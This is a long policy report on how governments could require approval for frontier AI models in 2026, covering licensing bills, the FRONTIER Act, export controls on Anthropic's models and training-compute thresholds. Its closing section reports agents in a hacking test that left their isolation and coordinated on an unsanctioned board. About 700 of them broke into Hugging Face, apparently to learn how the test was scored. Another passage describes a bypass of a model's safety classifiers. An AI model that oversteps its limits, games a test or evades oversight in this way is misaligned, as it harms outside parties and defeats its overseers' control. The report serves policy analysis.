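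Anthropic took the opposite side eight days after OpenAI. Its framework, published with an essay by Dario Amodei, proposed aviation-style testing and would let the government block a deployment that failed or reverse it afterwards. The bill Anthropic has circulated is weaker, because officials would first have to persuade a federal judge. Others want the government to be able to intervene, but not necessarily to license every model. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Sanders-Casar bill goes furthest, requiring approval before both development and deployment. Opponents include the Cato Institute, which fears that officials would use the power to punish companies they dislike.

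### The FRONTIER Act's emergency brake

The main bipartisan effort in the House has not proposed general government approval of AI models. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan began with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft dated June 2. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would publish safety frameworks and risk reports, and verifiers certified by CAISI would audit them. The draft also included a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, which had already brought Trahan criticism, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call. The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

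In July the two sponsors introduced part of that framework as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the day of release. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company must hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

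The bill bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement and a paid fee. This looks like a license, but the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a company because its model is unsafe.

The verifiers have more influence, though they don't approve releases either. They must report at least every six months, and a company could release and replace a model within that time. A verifier must file an extra report within seven days of deciding that a new capability has undermined its earlier conclusions, and the department can order an assessment at any time. The company must describe its response to each recommendation and can be fined up to $1 million a day if it doesn't. Whether it must make the recommended changes would depend on regulations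 that Commerce has yet to write.

The developer chooses its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by having the department revoke a verifier's license if models it passed turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy. Protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

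The Commerce Secretary can still suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines catastrophe by the same casualty and dollar thresholds as Anthropic's draft. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. Except for constitutional claims, the company can't go to court until the order is final. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 10 years.

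The Secretary could use this power before a model's release, because it covers development and internal use. Unlike an approval requirement, it depends on the Secretary noticing the danger, gathering evidence and issuing the order. Officials might learn of a danger from a verifier, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers don't need a verifier, so officials would depend more on those companies' own reports.

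Under the bill, the President and agencies could use only these orders to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who relied on a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could argue that the limit didn't apply. The bill would not require federal approval before release. It would also bar states from placing new duties on developers in several areas, including any requirement to get approval before release as a way of reducing catastrophic risk.

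Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would require approval before release, but a state could probably still adopt that requirement.

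### What the states and the European Union require

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. SB 53 does not require government approval to release a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

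The duty to follow a published framework can still affect a release. If a company has promised not to deploy a model with certain dangerous abilities until specified safeguards are in place, deploying it without them is illegal. But the company writes the promise and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The independent audits now being added to such laws are similarly limited. Khan notes that they test whether a company follows its own framework, which may itself be poor.

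New York came closer to forbidding dangerous releases. In June 2025, the legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred a developer from deploying a model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but left that judgment to the developer. Governor Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois' SB 315 also requires published frameworks and incident reports, along with the yearly audits that begin in 2028.

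Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The developer must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The developer needs no permission to release the model and doesn't have to wait after notifying the Commission.

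The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting or withdrawing a hosted model could be almost as effective as refusing permission to release it, if the Commission acted before much harm occurred. These powers would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

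| Proposal or law | Position in December 2026 | Duty before release | Can the authority stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Certified Safe* | Research proposal | Win approval to train, then to deploy | Yes, by withholding either approval |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not passed | Join the testing program and supply materials | Only if the company doesn't take part |
| OpenAI blueprint | Company proposal | Undergo a CAISI evaluation, unless CAISI is late | No |
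| Anthropic framework | Company proposal | Undergo testing | Yes, and it can reverse a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed; under revision | Publish a risk report; large developers also register | Only by an emergency order |
| SB 53 | In force | Publish a risk report | No |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a risk report | No |
| SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Publish a framework | No |
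| EU AI Act | In force | Notify, test and reduce risks | Not in advance; it can restrict or withdraw the model later |

### After the November elections

Any federal bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced in the new Congress. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau and colleagues report. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write legislation.

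A strong licensing law remains unlikely before 2029. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67. Trump would probably resist compulsory approval. The White House cut the review window in his June order on voluntary testing from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 to meet industry concerns, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). House Democrats also disagree over whether to create a special AI panel. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has left the possibility open, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

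An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act is more likely to pass than a licensing requirement, because it already has Republican sponsors and wouldn't delay ordinary releases. State legislatures may act before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and any of those states could go further than California by requiring approval before release, unless Congress first bars states from doing so.

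## How the US government came to control model releases in 2026

In 2026, no federal statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to get permission before releasing a model. Both companies still held models back because of the Trump administration, which objected to Anthropic's plans in April and cleared an OpenAI launch in July.

### From an objection to an executive order

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Only selected partners got access, through Project Glasswing, a program for defensive security work. Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House opposed the expansion, citing computing capacity and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

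That objection had no legal force, but Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on how its models would be used. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that in May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a security review before release and compared it to drug approval. The order Trump signed on June 2 differed little from a leaked draft he had declined to sign, except that it cut the review window from 90 days to 30.

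The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners would get it early.

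The 30 days come before the release to those partners, which may itself come well before the public release. The order neither authorizes a delay between the two releases nor limits its length. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology without being covered.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models, and it does not rule out other restrictions on those models. The order also preserves agencies' powers under other laws and gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against a model ten days later, and Anthropic could not have relied on the disclaimer to sue.

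### The June 12 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, before the framework existed. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch.

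Amazon researchers then reported a way to get around them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a day of urgent talks followed. According to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (summarised in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

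At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted by News Times (2026). It also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

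Under the export rules, a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the restriction also applied to visitors and foreign workers in the country, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

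The restrictions also affected companies with no direct account for either model. Many businesses build AI models into their own tools, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee using such a tool might also be receiving a controlled export. The firm called the restrictions the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

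Anthropic called the evidence thin. It said the government had described only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would halt almost all new releases. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process based on technical facts.

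Officials described a more serious flaw and an uncooperative company. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take weeks, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. These reasons call for different remedies, because Anthropic could repair a faulty safeguard but could not secure the government's computers.

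### How access returned

Commerce first made an exception for Mythos. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and that suitable safeguards were in place. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, remained restricted.

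Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Fable would pass a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and tell the user. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

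By then Anthropic had tested the Amazon findings on other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every other model Anthropic tried could do that too. These results are good evidence that the reported findings gave attackers little new help. They don't show whether the same technique could have obtained something worse, since a method that gets an easy request past a filter might also work on a harder one. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos, but the company had an interest in that conclusion. It also says researchers at CAISI, part of the department that had issued the directive, tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

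When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it committed to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It presented these commitments as extensions of its existing cooperation, and it is not clear which of them, if any, Commerce had demanded. Lutnick wrote on X that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Neither side had published a standard in advance for restoring access.

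### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. It had planned to open them to everyone but began with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to a statement quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach general release as fast as it could.

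Accounts differ on how closely officials controlled the list of customers. OpenAI described sharing names with the government, which is closer to notifying it than asking for its approval. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted the participants, which implies it could reject one. OpenAI told the public only after the news had leaked, and it described the reviews as unsustainable.

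On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The preview had lasted 12 days. No law had prevented OpenAI from launching broadly on June 26, but it had just seen Commerce force a competitor's models offline after a similar request failed.

In mid-July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was now deciding which companies got early access to the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' republication of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

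The order's framework was supposed to make this clearer. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review process and the definition of a frontier model remained uncertain in late July, as officials neared a final version. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops a company from sharing a model with a foreign government.

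On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House Accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It gives developers no criteria for approval and no way to challenge a delay.

Under these arrangements, the public may never learn why a company limits a release. A company can choose a small preview for its own safety reasons or because an official asked for one, and outsiders can't tell which from the product. The GPT-5.6 request became known through a leak and OpenAI's statement. Requests made under an unpublished framework can stay secret, so the number of known requests is a poor guide to how often the government has intervened since July.

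### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a license before sensitive technology goes abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the law, normally by publishing rules and a list of controlled items. The bureau can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

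The June letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Yet the restriction covered foreign persons of every nationality, and the letter did not explain what military use it was meant to prevent. The letter also relied on the act's provision for interim controls on emerging technology. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires before such controls.

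Even if those authorities applied, Commerce would still have to show that using a hosted model is an export. If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarise a contract, her request goes to a server run for Anthropic, and the summary comes back as text. The model's weights never leave the server, so she uses the technology without receiving it, much as a customer who rents time on a distant computer does not import the computer.

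The rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer from Canada who can copy the weights probably falls under this rule. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a Canadian who types questions into the public app, because the bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

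Commerce has two plausible replies. One relies on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. A foreign laboratory could extract some of the technology this way without seeing the weights. But reconstructing source code from object code is also extraction, and the rules exclude that case.

The other reply is that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain items, including software for cyberattacks, so a detailed answer about an attack might count. Rozenshtein considers this theory arguable. But the letter also covered harmless answers, such as contract summaries, which the theory doesn't reach. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about that.

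Congress and the bureau had both acted as if the law did not clearly cover remote use. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which the bureau had supported and which would extend export controls to foreign users who reach controlled American technology over a network.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the US government over the directive on June 23. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and it called the harm to its business "existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the directive exceeded the department's statutory powers. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.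 The Supreme Court had relied on that doctrine in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on the directive.

In November the bureau issued an interim rule restricting foreign companies' remote access to advanced American chips in data centers. It had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new position a significant exception to that guidance. The rule also formally removed a Biden-era control on the weights of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Commerce now has its own precedent for regulating remote use, though only of chips.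 Its control list has no standing entry for model weights, so if it wants to stop a release, it is more likely to send another sudden letter to one company.

### The First Amendment objection

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, bear the burden of proof, and get a prompt ruling from a court. If a model's weights or answers count as protected speech, a licensing system for models would need similar safeguards.

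Export licensing has faced this objection before. The law firm Stagg, P.C. (2017) asked the Supreme Court to stop the government from requiring a license to republish already public technical information about weapons. It complained that officials could refuse a license for any reason, had no meaningful deadline, and faced no judicial review. The June letter similarly gave no criteria and lasted "until further notice". The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency, but courts can still hear claims that an agency exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

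Stagg's case also shows that such a challenge is hard to win in time. The district court assumed that the restraint was unconstitutional and found that it caused the firm irreparable harm, but still refused an injunction because of the government's interest in national security.

The government could also argue that a hacking tool is conduct, even if it is made of code and communicates in words. Federal appeals courts have disagreed over when the First Amendment covers computer code. An order aimed at a model's ability to break into computers is easier to defend than one aimed at the opinions in its output. Defenders of licensing can add that the Constitution allows the government to require a license even for speech if the procedure is fair, so Congress could meet the First Amendment objection by writing fair procedures into the law.

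That reply is persuasive for a statute with published criteria, a deadline and access to a judge, but weak for a secret letter with no end date. Open weights raise a harder problem, because publishing a file for anyone to read is closer to traditional speech than running a paid service is. The constitutional objection is therefore strongest for open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse and for which prior review would be most useful.

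### Voluntary, or a license?

The administration says that companies take part by choice. The June order's disclaimer was a smaller concession than it seemed, because the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without support from a statute, as Just Security points out, and the order invoked no such statute. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that the classified benchmark gives the government a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

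Critics on the left and right say that a licensing system already exists. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration sets the standards, chooses the early users and decides when the public gets a model. Both it and the Cato Institute fear that a president could use this power against his opponents. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the June directive the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release, but agreed that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

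Official inaction would have had a different effect at each stage. Fable went on sale on June 9 without any approval, so there was no approval requirement at release. After June 12, the model would have stayed unavailable to foreign users indefinitely unless Commerce acted, so restarting that access did require approval. OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 without a response from officials, but it waited. Of the three stages, this one worked most like licensing, although it was the least like licensing in law. It is also the hardest to challenge, because there was no order for a court to review.

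Some critics of the directive want Congress to create a better version of the power behind it. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* also supports oversight but objects that the administration used the fastest and least accountable tool it had.

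Rasser, an executive at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a new agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release. He argues that this would add little delay because developers already spend that period testing, and that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown. The agency would check claims of urgent threats within 72 hours and could impose a temporary order matched to the danger. For a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards, the order might require only a repair and monitoring. The government would have to justify any order in writing within 30 days, or the order would lapse.

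The 30-day limit alone would not have shortened June's 18-day suspension. The 72-hour check might have, if the examiners had found what Anthropic later reported about other models. That would have depended on staff who already knew the model, and CAISI had only about 30 employees in July. If the examiners had instead confirmed the government's account, Anthropic would at least have received the evidence in writing and could have taken it to a judge.

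## Which models need approval, and whether training and internal use count

An approval law has to specify which models it covers and which steps need consent. Legislators have usually picked the models by a number that a company can work out before training starts, and have attached most duties to release. Both choices leave gaps, some of which appear in the hypothetical case of a company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, pays $90 million for the computing, earns $600 million a year, and finds that the model scores very well on hacking tests.

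### Compute, cost and revenue

The usual American threshold for training compute is 10^26 operations, and the European one is 10^25. Developers plan compute in advance, so they know before a run whether the law will apply, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold in 2023 as an initial way to find models that might be dangerous, and expected regulators to refine the test later. A compute threshold misses smaller models that get the same abilities from better data or methods. It also doesn't count the extra computing that a finished model may use to answer each question.

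A regulator can only roughly check a training run's compute from outside the company. Suppose the imaginary company used 25,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and that delays held them to 40 percent of that speed. Together they would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach 8 × 10^25 in about 93 days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could conclude that the run used at most 2 × 10^26 operations, which is twice the American threshold. The inspector would need the company's logs to find out whether the model had crossed that threshold.

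The result also depends on which training the law counts. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as for the original run. The imaginary model would therefore become a frontier model if the company used slightly more than 2 × 10^25 operations on later training. Officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years, but they could only raise it, even though improvements in algorithms are a reason to lower it.

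New York's RAISE Act originally had a cost test as well. It covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing, until the final version adopted California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 1047 had combined the same two thresholds. A cost test exempts developers with small budgets, but whether a model is covered can depend on chip prices. The imaginary run takes about 56 million chip-hours, so a $90 million bill means a price of $1.62 per chip-hour. At $2, it would cost $111 million and exceed the cost threshold. At less than $1.44, a run of 10^26 operations would cost under $100 million, and a law that required both tests would not cover it. Auditors can check invoices from a cloud provider, but a company that owns its chips has to estimate a price.

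Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because companies already keep accounts for investors and tax authorities. It reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. It can also miss a laboratory funded by investors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company reaches each higher tier only if it exceeds both a revenue limit and a spending limit. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion on AI in three years and earned $40 million would not need a published safety framework or an outside verifier. Such a laboratory might well be keeping its best models for its own use, since selling access to them would bring in revenue. Anthropic's June framework avoids this problem, according to Baker Botts, because a developer of very large models is covered if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly research budget for AI exceeds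 $1 billion.

### Measuring what a model can do

Legislators could also use a capability threshold, which would cover a small, cheap model that was good at hacking and exempt a large one that was not. But testers can't measure a model's capabilities until it exists, so a company couldn't know before training whether it needed permission. A low score may only mean that the testers didn't find the right prompts or tools, and checking the result takes skilled staff with access to the model. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as those that could have dangerous abilities, so that safety rules apply before anyone has found the danger. They concede their definition is too imprecise for a regulation.

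The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence by capabilities that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorization, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, so which models the bill covers depends heavily on whether a model must have all of these capabilities or only some.

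The White House's June order uses a classified cyber benchmark, which would be harder to train for than a public test. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria. Outsiders can't check whether officials treat two companies' models alike.

It would make sense to use compute and capability together. Developers of models above a low compute threshold, perhaps the European one, could have to notify the authority and submit to tests, and the results could determine which models need approval. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that did not pass, combined the two more crudely. It would have covered models above 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work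 in fields such as biology or hacking. Almost every model that large is general-purpose, so the condition about purpose would have excluded very few.

### Which rules cover the imaginary model

The model falls 20 percent short of the American compute threshold and 10 percent short of the old cost threshold.

| Rule | Trigger | Does it cover the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No, despite the company's revenue |
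| RAISE Act as first passed, and SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | No, on both tests |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, including later training | Not yet |
| Anthropic framework | Very large models, plus AI revenue or research spending | It meets the revenue test if the money comes from AI; the rest depends on what counts as very large |
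| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Yes, if the company offers it in the EU |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber benchmark | Probably, but participation is voluntary |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A list of abilities | Possibly |

The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk because of the model's abilities. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it poses no such risk, but the imaginary company would have difficulty convincing the Commission because of its model's hacking scores.

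If the company instead trained the model 30 percent longer, training would pass 10^26 operations and the company would have all of California's duties for large developers, even if the model's abilities barely improved. The state laws don't consider hacking scores when determining which models to cover. Among the rules in the table, only the Sanders-Casar bill could require the company to wait for approval.

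### The case for an earlier gate

Requiring approval only at release leaves the developer free to use a finished model internally, sometimes for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It also cites an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026.

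Internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than released ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, which companies use for research. An internal model may also be able to read private code, change experimental software, start training runs or direct other models. Companies accept this because the users are employees. But an employee could still misuse the model, and a mistake by a model with these permissions could do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer.

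Companies already give these models a large amount of work. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's estimate in late 2025 that AI wrote about 90 percent of the code inside Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

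If a company uses a model with a hidden fault to help build its next one, the model might write flawed training code or run a poor safety test. A regulator who examined the new model only at release would see only the result. The public would also have no say over how quickly a company used its models to build stronger ones.

Requiring approval before training could also reduce the risk of theft, since the weights may be exposed for months before release. Kwon and Casper list protections such as isolating development from the internet, monitoring insiders and checking suppliers. These cost money and slow the work, so a company racing its rivals has a reason to skimp on them. A regulator could require them before training starts, as *Certified Safe* proposes.

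Requiring approval only for release could also encourage companies to keep their strongest models internal. Companies could still profit from those models' research or trading decisions without asking for permission.

### How current laws treat internal use

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk to include risks from developing, storing and using a model. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months. New York will require them too. Kwon and Casper point out that the summaries leave out the underlying test data and that neither state has a way to verify them. A company that released a model after two months of internal use might not have to send a summary first.

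Both states also expect a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines "extensively". New York's financial regulator might define it, since the amended act gives the regulator broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

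Lawyers haven't settled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. Pistillo's most persuasive argument is that supplying an AI system for one's own use counts as putting it into service, and that the Act treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. A model would then fall under the Act if its developer built it into a coding agent for its own engineers. But one of the Act's explanatory recitals exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exemption for research, although research on its next commercial model looks essential to a product.

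The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment would not cover internal use, and officials could request materials only from companies they already knew about. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because the regulator needs information to establish that a company is covered but can't demand that information until it knows the company is covered.

### The Hugging Face break-in

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. The agents included a model OpenAI had not yet released. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how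 the test was scored.

Requiring approval only at release would not have affected the unreleased model, because OpenAI would not yet have needed permission to use it. Reviewers of the other models might in principle have noticed that they would attack outside systems to get a better score. But the reviewers would have been judging a service for customers, and a license to sell that service would not normally cover how OpenAI set up its own tests. After the attack, a regulator could have blocked the new model's release until OpenAI explained what had happened. That would have protected the public from a repeat, but it would not have helped Hugging Face.

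Requiring approval before release might even make such accidents more likely, because companies would have to show how good their models were at hacking and would therefore run more of the kind of test that went wrong in July. Any law that requires dangerous tests should also set rules for running them.

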